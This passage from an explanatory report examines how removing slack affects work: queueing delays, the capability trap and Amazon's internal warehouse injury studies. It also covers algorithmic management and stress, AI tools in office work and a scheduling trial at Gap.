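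Porters slowed down by about 0.9% for every ten percentage points of extra load over the previous four hours. The hospital kept no record of errors such as taking a patient to the wrong place, so Kc and Terwiesch could not tell whether quality fell when porters worked faster.

Kc and Terwiesch did have outcomes for surgery. They followed 2,740 heart and chest patients admitted from 2003 to 2006, who stayed 13 days on average. They measured load by the share of beds in use, and "overwork" by how far load had run above its expected level in the week before a patient arrived. At a given level of overwork, a 10% rise in load went with stays about 20% shorter, or roughly two and a half days. But a week in which load ran one percentage point above its expected level made later stays 2% longer. When they left overwork out of the calculation, the same 10% rise in load shortened stays by only about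 5%, because the effects of overwork offset much of the time saved by working faster.

Patients who arrived after a heavy week were also more likely to die in the hospital. Kc and Terwiesch write that a 10% increase in overwork raises mortality by 2.2%, but their formula shows that they mean 2.2 percentage points, or about a third of the average death rate of 6.8%. Few weeks were that much heavier than expected, and the estimate is imprecise: the odds of dying could plausibly rise by anything from under 10% to about 90%. Crowding by itself had no clear effect on deaths in the hospital, and early discharge had only a tiny effect on deaths afterwards. The study covers one hospital, and heavy weeks may have brought in sicker patients in ways that its 19 medical risk factors missed. Still, few managers would knowingly accept even the smallest plausible increase in deaths to save on beds.

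*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, by Jillian Berry Jaeker and Anita Tucker, found in a larger sample of hospitals that as occupancy rises, patients' stays first lengthen, then shorten as staff speed up, then lengthen again once staff can't work any faster. The study estimated that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved these hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

People can also shorten a queue by doing less for each customer. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, studied a center that handled consumer loans for a large British bank. They built a simulation of the center, using interviews and observation to model how people made decisions, and fitted it to the bank's records. When work piled up, employees worked overtime and spent less time on each order. The shorter time eventually seemed normal, and the old standard did not return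 when the pressure eased. A temporary staff shortage could therefore permanently lower the quality of service, and it also cost the bank revenue.

When managers count orders per employee, this decline looks like higher productivity, so they may plan for fewer staff the next year. A simulation fitted to one office can show how such a decline happens, but not how common it is.

Reviewers who cut corners may be responding sensibly to a backlog rather than being lazy. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute spent checking an AI's draft delays everything behind it, so a check causes more total delay when the queue is longer. As the queue grows, the reviewer's best response is to let more drafts through unread and spend less time on the ones that still look risky. Checking therefore gets weaker when the most work is passing through.

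### Maintenance, training and the capability trap

Workers can use spare time to oil machines, teach newcomers and find out why the same fault keeps coming back. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies to explain what happens when workers lose that time. In their account, output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour yields. Capability grows slowly with improvement work and decays without it.

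If a crew spends 36 hours a week on production and four on maintenance, a manager who is behind target can raise output by 11% at once by canceling the maintenance. But if the neglected machines then lose 2% of their yield every month, the gain is gone in the sixth month and output keeps falling. By then the crew is further behind than before and has even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this loop the capability trap. The loop can also run in the other direction, since fewer breakdowns leave more time for the maintenance that prevents them.

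Intelligent managers fall into the trap because they see the benefit quickly, while the harm comes later and often looks like somebody else's fault. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a firm pressures each employee for six more productive hours a week. Employees find two of the hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and the other four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. Their managers see six extra hours and conclude that people had been idling three times as much as they really were, which seems to justify more pressure.

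In 1991 the chemical company DuPont found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, while its equipment was running 10–15% less. A team there turned its analysis into a game in which employees ran an imaginary plant and saw what happened when they skimped on planned maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that adopted the resulting program by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

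A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, took up the same approach in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, which would have ended most such programs. Later, the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which took two weeks and $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years but thought they had no time.

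DuPont did not choose the plants at random, so the ones that joined may have had more motivated managers, and the refinery's figures come largely from its own staff. These weaknesses don't easily explain the butane result, though. Those workers already had the knowledge and most of the equipment, and what they did with two free weeks was worth far more than anything else they could have produced in that time.

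### When less slack is better

Slack can also hide problems, and this is the best argument for removing it. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, describe an electronics division of an American carmaker where supervisors had to keep every worker and machine busy all the time. They let half-finished parts pile up between machines so that a breakdown at one would not idle the next. When a new manager followed one product through the plant, it took 18 days to make, and the plant was adding value to it for 0.5% of that time, or a little over two hours. Because of the piles, a machine could also make many bad parts before anyone further down the line noticed.

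Between 1988 and 1995 the division cut its average manufacturing time from about 15 days to less than one. Quality improved and profits rose. Clearing the piles also freed enough space to make two of five planned new plants unnecessary, which saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Lean production rests on similar reasoning. Toyota kept stocks low partly so that faults would show up at once, and gave workers a cord to stop the line when they did.

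This is a strong case against holding stock but a weak one for filling every minute of people's time. The stock was there because supervisors had to keep everyone busy. Whenever someone had tried to cut it, machines had run short of parts and stood idle, and plant managers had demanded it back. The division finally cut the stock by tracking down the causes of delay, which took a lot of staff time, including a two-day course for almost every manufacturing engineer and supervisor. Repenning and Sterman chose this program because it was a dramatic success, so it doesn't show how such efforts usually turn out.

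Too much spare time can also do harm. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 departments of two multinational companies. They asked managers how much output would suffer if a tenth of the department's staff time or budget were diverted, and treated a small expected loss as a sign of slack. Innovation rose with slack up to a point and then fell. They argue that some slack lets people try things that may not work, but with a lot of it people lose the discipline to drop the things that fail.

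That finding is plausible, but it doesn't give managers a target amount of slack. Later research is mixed, partly because it often measures slack by a firm's finances rather than its employees' time. *An empirical analysis of the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance* examined profitability and sales growth at American firms and found that the turning points mostly lay outside the range of the data. For most of those firms, then, more slack of a given kind was consistently either helpful or harmful.

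Some companies have deliberately given employees slack. 3M credits the Post-it Note to its 1948 decision to let employees spend 15% of their paid time on side projects, and Google credits Gmail to a similar 20% rule, according to MIT's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?*. Few firms have kept such a program as long as 3M has. The famous successes are a biased sample, since companies don't advertise the side projects that failed.

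### Telling useful slack from waste

One way to tell whether slack is waste is to compare its cost with the waiting it prevents. In the ten-minute example, running at 80% utilization instead of 90% takes 1.4 more paid minutes per task and saves 50 minutes of waiting. At a wage of $30 an hour, the company pays about 83 cents for each hour of waiting it avoids. That is worth paying if the delay affects a patient with chest pain, or a colleague on the same wage who can't continue without an answer. It is a waste if the delay only affects a parcel that will leave on the six o'clock van either way. Further slack quickly becomes more expensive. Going down from 80% to 50% costs $7.50 for each hour of waiting avoided, so 50% would be too low for some services that should not run at 95%.

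Whether slack is waste also depends on whether anyone can remove the cause of the variation it covers. Stock that covers for an unreliable machine is a good candidate for cutting once someone has had time to fix the machine, but spare staff who cover for illness and Monday-morning rushes are still needed because both will continue.

The labeler's 40 spare seconds a minute add up to four hours in a six-hour stretch, but nobody can overhaul a conveyor or train a new colleague in 40-second pieces. Taking more orders wouldn't fill the gaps either, because the packer sends only one box a minute. If the company gave the labeler a second job for part of the day and left the rest of the spare time in one block, it would get more out of the same wage. It should still leave some of the pauses, because they also provide rest, and Amazon's own researchers have linked more flexible time off to fewer injuries.

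When managers can't calculate whether slack is needed, they can remove a little and see what happens. They would have to track waiting times, errors and breakdowns as well as output. They would also have to do so for longer than a quarter, because the harm can take time to show, as it did for the crew that stopped maintaining its machines and had five good months before problems appeared.

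## Injuries where software sets the pace

Injuries from overwork can take a while to appear. A picker may keep up with the software for months before a shoulder starts to hurt. Musculoskeletal disorders, the strains and sprains that come from repeated movements, awkward postures and heavy lifting, make up more than half of the injuries Amazon records. The packing-line calculations assume that people can keep a machine's pace, so they don't account for these injuries.

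Few companies have as much data on that assumption as Amazon, and its staff have tested it several times. Most of what outsiders know about these studies comes from the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee.

### Project Soteria

Early in the pandemic, injury rates in Amazon's warehouses fell to 40% below their 2019 level. Amazon set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why and to keep the rates down. The team called its work the company's first comprehensive analysis of what causes injuries. Using more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, the team examined 42 variables, including staffing, customer demand, past injuries and disciplinary write-ups.

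Injury rates were most closely linked to the number of orders at a site, the number of products each employee handled per hour and the total weight they lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for working too slowly, and more than doubled after a second. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were to blame.

Amazon had also relaxed its rules that spring. It stopped monitoring rates in early March, paused speed write-ups two weeks later and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May. Idle time went up, and the team thought this broke up the long stretches of fast work. The team calculated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time (leave a worker can take without risking their job) lowered an average full-time employee's likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. Amazon was apparently considering cutting unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26,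 which the team warned would raise reported injuries by 25%.

None of this proves that speed causes injuries. The pandemic changed what people ordered, who came to work and perhaps how willing workers were to visit a first-aid room. Amazon changed several rules within weeks of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. A sore back can also slow a worker down and lead to a write-up, rather than result from one. Someone with leave to spare can rest a sore wrist at home without telling anyone. That would reduce reported injuries by more than actual ones, though the rest might also stop the wrist from getting worse.

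### The "injury-productivity trade-off"

The team recommended that Amazon keep the pause on speed discipline and test more flexible time at a few sites. Senior managers rejected both ideas. According to the team's report of August 2020, the managers wanted "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. For a time, Amazon followed a milder proposal to write up only the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%.

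The August report also discussed an "injury-productivity trade-off". The team had started by asking how to reduce injuries, but now it asked how fast people could work without more of them getting hurt. For pickers in robotic warehouses, its model's answer was 341 units an hour, 21% more than the rate of 282 at the time.

That rate depended on seven other changes. Amazon would have had to raise staffing by 26%, to the full planned number, and increase unpaid time off by more than 600%. It would also have had to issue many more write-ups, even though the same report linked write-ups to a higher risk of injury. The Senate staff saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan. If the model is right, it is a good argument for slack, because people could pick a fifth faster without extra injuries only if the warehouse had more staff and gave them far more unpaid time off.

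A later trial tested a cheaper idea, job rotation. From April to June 2021, a warehouse in Washington State moved pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of their shift, and their musculoskeletal injuries fell by half. The average pick rate dropped from 300 an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The trial covered only one site for three months, so some of the improvement may have been luck. If the result held elsewhere, rotation would cost Amazon very little. The company says it has introduced some job rotation, but it gave the Senate staff no evidence that this came from the trial.

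### Project Elderwand

Another internal study, Project Elderwand, began around 2021 and looked at how often a person can safely repeat one movement. It studied pickers in robotic warehouses, who stand at a station while robots bring them shelves. The team estimated the cumulative strain on the lower back and calculated an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour, allowing for an hour of breaks. The average picker was making 2,398 a shift, and at some sites the number could pass 3,000. Soteria's 341 units an hour would come to 3,069 in a shift, 58% over Elderwand's limit.

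The team estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. That figure is somewhat suspect because the limit of 1,940 picks is also 19.1% below 2,398. The team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. Yet it also estimated that every extra 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies that the limit would reduce risk by only about 3% or 4%. The claim that the limit would reduce risk is much more believable than the 19.1% figure.

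Amazon already had software that interrupted workers once an hour to suggest 30 seconds of stretching or breathing exercises. The Elderwand team wanted to extend it so that anyone working faster than the limit allowed would receive no more work until they took a break. The team proposed starting with a small trial, mainly to see whether the change would disrupt operations, and warned that the sample would be too small to show an effect on injuries.

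Amazon says the trial showed that the limit was ineffective. But in a Washington State court case, an Amazon witness said that technical problems had kept the software from enforcing the limit. A trial in which nobody had to keep to the limit can't show whether it protects people's backs. Amazon could have tried again with better software or lowered the rates it expected. The witness did not know of any attempt to enforce the limit, and several pickers told Senate staff that managers expected 350 items an hour.

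Amazon kept the hourly messages, although it acknowledged in an internal document that they had not reduced recorded musculoskeletal injuries. It has also changed the work without requiring anyone to slow down. Its software now directs more picking and stowing to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which Amazon says has cut cumulative force by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder. Some sites have adjustable workstations and redesigned packing stations.

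### Amazon's rival analysis

In 2022 Soteria's team proposed slowing the robots to give pickers 10 to 15 seconds of rest before each new shelf arrived. By then, Amazon's head of workplace safety had asked a different team, Core AI, to check Soteria's work. Core AI's economists, engineers and scientists analyzed data from May 2020 to March 2022 and found no statistically significant sign that speed caused injuries, nearly the opposite of Soteria's conclusion. Workers who averaged 250 units an hour had about half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might suffer from "frailty", a greater intrinsic likelihood of getting hurt. It advised against slowing the robots, and Amazon dropped the idea.

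Core AI compared fast workers with slow ones, but a manager who sets a target needs to know what happens when the same person has to speed up. A strong, experienced picker may handle 250 items an hour more safely than a beginner handles 100, and still get hurt at 350. The Core AI team acknowledged that it had no data on the rates managers expected, that it could not follow individuals over time, and that people may slow down before they report an injury. One worker told the Senate staff that he used to make 212 picks an hour and could manage only 55 after hurting his shoulder. If he got hurt again, he would appear in Core AI's data as a slow worker with an injury.

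Even if some workers are frailer than others, the assumption that people can keep a machine's pace is still wrong, because the frailer ones can't. Amazon would have to slow the work down for them, give them different jobs or accept that it will injure them.

Core AI's criticism of Soteria still has some merit. Austin Nichols, an economist on the team, testified that Soteria had not accounted for other factors that might explain its results, and disputed that the pause in disciplining workers for speed had reduced injuries. A third internal analysis, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team, had similar weaknesses. Using data from 2017 to 2022, the team found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in one type of robotic warehouse but a weak one or none in several other types of building, and could not explain the difference.

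Amazon says it never used Soteria's paper and that its own experts showed the paper to be flawed. Core AI's review is a good reason not to rely on Soteria's exact numbers, but it came two years after managers rejected the first recommendations in 2020 and doesn't explain why they did. The only reason given in the documents Amazon released is concern about productivity and on-time delivery. Amazon released few documents, with no emails and nothing Soteria wrote before August 2020, so Senate staff had to reconstruct the decision from a short passage in a later report.

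Amazon's main argument is that if speed caused injuries, injuries should have risen as deliveries got faster. Between 2019 and 2023 its deliveries got faster, but recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 28%, and injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least a day fell by 75%. Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers and cutting out steps, not to pushing people harder.

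That may well be true, but it concerns delivery time, while the internal studies were about how many items a person handles per hour. A parcel from a nearby warehouse arrives sooner even if the picker works no faster. The fall in injuries is good news, but it can't show that faster picking is safe.

### How Amazon compares with other warehouses

US companies must report recordable injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The injury rate is usually the number of cases a year per 100 full-time workers. Amazon and the Senate staff agree on most of the 2023 figures but disagree about which to compare.

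| Group, 2023 | Recordable injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| Amazon warehouses | 6.5 |
| All US warehouses | 4.8 |
| US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees | 5.4 |
| Amazon courier and express delivery | 6.3 |
| All US courier and express delivery | 9.7 |

Amazon compares its injury rate with that of other large warehouses, because the buildings it includes average 1,400 employees. This puts its rate about a fifth above the benchmark, instead of over a third. The Senate staff object that only 168 of 419 Amazon warehouses had more than 1,000 employees. They add that Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in US warehouses that large, so the benchmark mostly compares Amazon with itself.

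A comparison with other companies' warehouses is more telling. The Senate staff calculate that Amazon's injury rate was nearly double theirs in every year from 2017 to 2023, although this comparison includes warehouses of all sizes. According to The Nation (2024), Amazon responds that competitors report injuries under different codes, which could leave some of their warehouses out of the comparison. This is a reasonable caution about the exact gap, but the missing warehouses would have to be very dangerous to close it. In delivery, which covers the transportation side of its network and typically has smaller buildings, Amazon's injury rate is much lower than average.

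Amazon's measured progress also depends on the starting year. The company usually starts from 2019, when its warehouse injury rate was 9.0, 24% higher than in 2017. Between 2017 and 2023, the rate fell by only about 10%.

Amazon says the recordable injury rate in its US warehouses in 2025 was 39% lower than in 2019 and 16% lower than in 2024. Applied to the 2019 rate, those percentages imply about 6.5 injuries per 100 workers in 2024 and 5.5 in 2025, so nearly all the improvement since 2023 came in 2025.

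*Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, points out that Amazon promised in 2021 to halve its injury rate by 2025. In 2024 the rate was still more than 80% above that goal, and 38% of the company's US workers were in buildings where the rate had risen since the year before. The rate fell in 2025 but still missed the goal, even if the goal is taken to be half of the 2019 peak, or 4.5.

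All these figures depend on Amazon recording injuries properly. The Senate staff doubted that it did, and in December 2024 federal prosecutors in New York were still investigating whether it had hidden its true injury rates. Amazon told the Senate staff that an OSHA investigation of its records had found only small clerical errors.

### Inspectors and judges

Washington State's Department of Labor and Industries tried to make Amazon slow its pace of work. In December 2021 its experts spent three days at a warehouse in Kent, near Seattle, using cameras and electronic monitors to measure how more than 50 employees bent, lifted and twisted. They found hazards in almost all the 12 tasks they studied. According to a Bloomberg article reproduced by the Strategic Organizing Center, about 40% of the employees they surveyed had felt pain in the previous week, and two-thirds of those had taken medication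 for it.

The department cited three warehouses a total of four times in 2021 and 2022 and ordered Amazon to reduce the pace of work. In the Kent citation, it accused the company of willfully breaking the law and fined it $60,000. The other fines were $7,000 each. In 2023, the department fined Amazon $85,800 over the pace of work at a fourth warehouse, in Spokane, which had the highest injury rate of any Amazon warehouse in the state (Rosenblatt, 2023, *Amazon fined again by WA safety regulators over Spokane warehouse work*).

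Amazon appealed the first four citations and won. Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed the case in July 2024, Insurance Journal's *Amazon Says Washington State Injury Case Has Been Dismissed* (2024) reports. Amazon says he ruled that the department had not shown that the pace was hazardous. The state board that hears such appeals upheld the decision that October, according to Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), and the department planned to appeal to superior court.

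This is the strongest evidence on Amazon's side. The judge heard six weeks of testimony, including evidence about Soteria's flaws, and Amazon's lawyers could question the state's experts. They had no chance to question the workers the Senate staff interviewed. But the department had to prove its case, and its failure to prove that the pace was hazardous does not show that the pace was safe. The case also covered only three of Amazon's hundreds of warehouses.

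OSHA inspected ten Amazon sites from the summer of 2022 onward and cited the company for putting workers at risk of back injuries and other musculoskeletal disorders. In December 2024, shortly before the cases were due to go to trial, the US Department of Labor announced a settlement covering all Amazon warehouses under federal jurisdiction. Amazon agreed to assess ergonomic risks at every site at least once a year, investigate and introduce feasible ways to reduce them, and meet OSHA twice a year to review the injury data. It also paid $145,000, more than 90% of the penalties OSHA had sought.

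The announcement mentions no limit on rates or repetitions. In Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Boost Worker Safety Nationwide to Settle OSHA Cases*, a company spokesperson says the settlement contained no claim of wrongdoing and no order to adopt new safety controls. The agreement is valuable mainly because it lets inspectors check whether Amazon follows its own ergonomic program, but it was to last only two years, and either side could seek to end it after one.

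### What robots change

According to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran used injury data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020 to test whether robots reduce injuries by taking over the heaviest work. They counted an injury, such as a broken bone or one from a bad fall, as severe if it made someone miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but not to time off.

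George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries. The increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

The researchers also analyzed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some said their employer expected two or three times as many picks as at older warehouses. The robots had taken over the long walks and heavy lifting, leaving people with more repetitive work. Walking between shelves is tiring, but it also rests the arms and shoulders. Pickers lose that rest when the shelf comes to them, much as the labeler would lose the spare seconds if a manager filled them with more labels.

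Whether robots reduce injuries overall depends on the initial mix of severe and non-severe injuries. At these percentages, a warehouse that had 50 of each would instead have 30 severe and about 89 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 100 to 119. The total rises whenever non-severe injuries make up more than about a third of the initial number. A larger total does not make the robots a mistake, because many workers would still prefer a higher chance of a sore wrist to a higher chance of a broken leg.

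Amazon says that in 2022 its recordable and lost-time injury rates were both lower at robotic sites than at its other sites. This could be consistent with the study, since the company may have improved its workstations after 2020. But a simple comparison of averages doesn't account for other differences between the buildings, such as their age or the goods they handle.

The study also helps explain why Amazon's lost-time rate has fallen so much faster than its recordable rate. A strained shoulder counts as lost time if the worker stays home, but not if the company finds them a lighter job. The Nation cites an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, that put Amazon's rate of light-duty cases at 5.1 per 100 workers, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Light duty can be good for an injured worker, who keeps earning and stays in touch with colleagues.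 But the more an employer uses it, the less its lost-time rate reflects how many people get hurt.

### Couriers racing the clock

Hurrying mostly puts warehouse workers at risk of strains, but it can get a courier hit by a car. China's two largest food-delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, used software to set a deadline for each order, and riders could lose pay for missing it. In September 2020, an investigation by the Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometer delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders told the magazine that they kept up by speeding, running red lights and riding against the traffic. This may have tightened the deadlines further, because the software learned from past trips and could treat times achieved by breaking the law as normal.

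The magazine also collected figures from traffic police. In Shanghai, an accident killed or injured a delivery rider every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017. In Chengdu, police recorded 196 accidents involving riders over seven months of 2018, in which 155 people were killed or injured.

These numbers show that the work was dangerous, but they don't measure how much of the danger came from the deadlines. Food delivery was growing quickly, so accidents would probably have risen even if every rider had kept the old one-hour deadline. A proper test would compare crashes per trip before and after a deadline changed. The riders' accounts are still believable, especially because the riders were paid by the order. American truck drivers paid by the load also drove more dangerously when they were short of time.

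Both platforms responded within about a day of the article. Ele.me promised a button that would let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, and many people complained that the company was making customers responsible for its deadlines. Meituan said it would give riders eight minutes of leeway and more time in bad weather. It later promised that by the end of 2025 it would stop fining riders for late deliveries. Riders who aren't fined for lateness have less reason to run red lights, although those paid by the order will still earn more by hurrying.

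## Work intensity, control over one's work, and stress

Accident records don't include a courier who races all day without crashing or a picker who goes home exhausted but unhurt. To find out what harm such work does, researchers ask how hard people have to work and how much say they have in how they do it.

Work intensity is how much effort a job demands per hour worked. Two packers who are both busy for the whole hour have the same utilization, but the one boxing car batteries works at a much higher intensity than the one boxing pillows. Intensity also includes mental effort, such as concentrating, coping with interruptions and keeping track of time. Job autonomy, or control, is the freedom to decide how, when and in what order to do one's work. A scanner that assigns the next item and times the worker can both raise intensity and reduce autonomy.

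### The demand–control model

In 1979 the American sociologist Robert Karasek argued that demanding work is most harmful to people who have little control over it. Using national surveys from the United States and Sweden, he sorted jobs by their psychological demands, such as speed and conflicting requests, and by "decision latitude", which combines the authority to make decisions with the chance to use one's skills.

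| | Low control | High control |
|---|---|---|
| **High demands** | High strain: a picker working to a rate | Active: a surgeon with a full list |
| **Low demands** | Passive: a night guard watching a screen | Low strain: a piano tuner who sets the appointments |

The picker and the surgeon may both be under pressure all day, but the surgeon can respond, for example by asking for help or postponing a less urgent case, while the picker can only go faster. Karasek thought that active jobs like the surgeon's could even be good for people because they learn from them. Later researchers added a third factor, support from colleagues and supervisors, which also tends to decline when nobody has time to talk.

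Researchers disagree about how demands and control combine. In the weaker version of the model, each matters separately, so extra work strains people with a lot of control as much as anyone else. In the stronger version, control buffers the effect of demands, so people with enough of it can take on more work with little harm to their health. Later studies have given more support to the weaker version, so an employer can't assume that giving people more control makes any pace harmless.

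The best evidence that high-strain jobs damage health comes from studies that followed people for years. *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki et al., 2012) pooled 13 European studies of about 197,000 workers, none of whom had the disease at the start. Those who reported both high demands and low control were 23% more likely than the others to have a heart attack or die of coronary heart disease. Only about 12 people in 1,000 did so over seven and a half years, so that is roughly three extra cases per 1,000.

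*Job strain as a risk factor for clinical depression* (Madsen et al., 2017) found a 77% higher risk of depression among people with job strain in published studies, but only a 27% higher risk in a larger set of unpublished data. Studies that found larger effects seem to have been more likely to be published. The same may be true of research on algorithmic management, which is newer and includes many small studies.

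### Health under algorithmic management

*Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (Martín, Jelenko and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 publications from 2022 to 2024, 33 of them journal articles. Eighteen researchers from eight national workplace-safety institutes selected them after screening more than 600 abstracts. The researchers conclude that algorithmic management tends to increase workload and time pressure while reducing workers' control and their contact with colleagues, which would put many algorithmically managed jobs in Karasek's high-strain group. They link these changes to stress, burnout, anxiety, fatigue and accidents.

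The EU's workplace safety agency analyzed answers from 27,250 workers and found that each one-point rise in how intensively an employer used algorithmic management was associated with 21% more psychosocial risks, such as time pressure, and 16.5% more health problems. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a center-left think tank, surveyed 5,141 Nordic workers in 2023 and found stress levels nearly twice as high in workplaces that used algorithmic management intensively as in those that didn't use it.

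Neither survey shows that the software caused the stress. Employers who already push people hard may be keener to buy monitoring software, and workers who are already exhausted may be more aware of being watched. The 21% is also hard to interpret, because a point on the researchers' scale doesn't correspond to a specific change a manager could make. A better study would follow the same workers before and after their employer introduced the software, and researchers are still calling for more studies of this kind.

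Martín and colleagues searched for publications that used the phrase "algorithmic management", so they could easily have missed a study of, say, call-center monitoring that used a different term.

Some effects of the software are probably good. Unclear instructions are a well-known source of stress, and a screen that shows exactly what to do next removes it. A program that assigns shifts by a fixed rule can spare people from having to please a supervisor. Cheon and Erickson cite research in which platforms' monitoring made women doing gig work feel safer. They also cite Kusk and Bossen's study of food couriers working under a gentler system, which Kusk and Bossen call "lenient algorithmic management". The couriers found ways to adjust their hours, jobs and vehicles.

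There is little direct evidence so far that any of this improves workers' health, though researchers have looked harder for harms than for benefits. Existing studies suggest that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have a say in how the employer uses it. Explaining how the software makes its decisions also seems to help, but less.

### Turning targets into games

Amazon's warehouse workers have found some control over their work through tricks that improve their numbers. Cheon and Erickson, who did two years of ethnographic research with them, explain these tricks as "work games". The sociologist Michael Burawoy developed this idea while working in a factory where people competed to beat their quotas, which they called "making out". Beating the quota brought extra pay, but Burawoy thought that neither the money nor fear of the boss could explain how absorbed everyone became,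 himself included. The game made repetitive work less frustrating, gave people the satisfaction of winning, and got more work out of them.

An Amazon picker who starts with a batch of chocolate bars to build up a lead is playing a similar game. The lead gives the picker some freedom to slow down later, a small gain in control. But the demands don't fall, and they may rise if working faster raises the rate expected the next week.

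Cheon and Erickson therefore treat many of the tricks as both resisting the system and going along with it. A manager who sees people competing cheerfully for a high rate shouldn't conclude that they like the rate. The study had 16 interviewees, so it can't show how common the games are or whether people who play them are less stressed than people who don't.

### Whether AI tools lighten office work

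Programmers and other office staff usually have far more control over their work than pickers, so studying them can help show what happens when demands rise and autonomy stays high. From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. Fortune (2026) reports that they drew on 40 in-depth interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company offered AI tools but did not require staff to use them, according to heise online's *Study*.

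Laura Counts, of Berkeley's business school, writes that these employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without being asked. Some ran several AI agents at once, or wrote code by hand while an AI wrote another version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' description of this and has noticed the same thing in his own work. He finds the extra productivity exhausting.

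These employees had plenty of autonomy and used it to take on more work, which suggests that control alone may not protect people from overwork. But the results are interim and come from one company, and interviews can't show how hard its staff would have worked without AI. The researchers' warnings about burnout are also predictions rather than findings.

In a six-month randomized experiment, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*) gave half of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms an AI assistant built into their email, document and meeting software. In the last three months, those who used the assistant spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or type of work people did.

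Because the assistant was assigned at random, this is much better evidence of cause than the Berkeley interviews. However, several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the assistant. It was also an early tool that helped mostly with correspondence, while today's programmers supervise agents that can write whole programs. Spending less time on email also doesn't necessarily mean less stress.

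There is less evidence on newer tools. In *The Illusion of Relief*, Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) surveyed 44 software practitioners at nine organizations. The practitioners reported saving time, but also putting effort into writing prompts, supplying context, and checking and correcting the AI's output. The researchers could not determine whether their total mental workload had gone up or down. *At What Cost?* (2026), a paper on developers' well-being, notes that only a few studies of AI-assisted programming have measured burnout, stress or work-life balance.

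Whether an AI tool relieves workers probably depends on who decides how to use the time it saves. A worker who saves an hour on email can go home earlier or start a project they have been putting off. If the employer raises its targets when it introduces the tool, the worker has to use that hour to meet them.

### Steadier hours in clothing stores

Many retailers use software to match staffing closely to the number of customers they expect, so shop assistants' hours can change from week to week and at short notice. A randomized trial of work schedules at the clothing retailer Gap tested whether an employer must give up some output to make work less stressful.

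From November 2015 to August 2016, researchers compared 19 randomly chosen stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas with nine others. All 28 had stopped using on-call shifts and were publishing their schedules two weeks ahead. The 19 stores also tried to keep shifts at regular times, offered some part-timers a minimum number of hours, and let staff swap shifts through an app without going to a manager.

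Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, report that the changes raised sales per labor hour by 5.1%. Sales were 3.3% higher, and the stores used 1.8% fewer labor hours. In a separate report on health, the team found that employees slept somewhat better and that some groups, such as parents, felt less stressed.

Part of the explanation is that the instability had come less from customers than from head office, which kept changing deliveries and promotions at short notice. In Kingman's formula, steadier work shortens queues without extra staff, and something similar may have happened here. Steadier hours may also have helped the stores keep experienced assistants, who tend to sell more.

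The Gap trial shows that welfare and output don't always conflict, but it was a single trial with a small sample of 28 stores, and they may conflict in other workplaces. Gap had avoidable disorder to remove, whereas slowing a warehouse picker from 350 items an hour to 216 might well reduce what the warehouse ships. The trial also gave people more control over when they worked without limiting how hard they had to work during their shifts.

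### Speaking up and organizing at Amazon

A single picker has little hope of changing the rate for a whole building, whereas a shop assistant can swap a shift without collective action. Workers who want to change the rate can complain to managers or form a union. Documents from a Canadian labor case show in unusual detail how Amazon responds to both.

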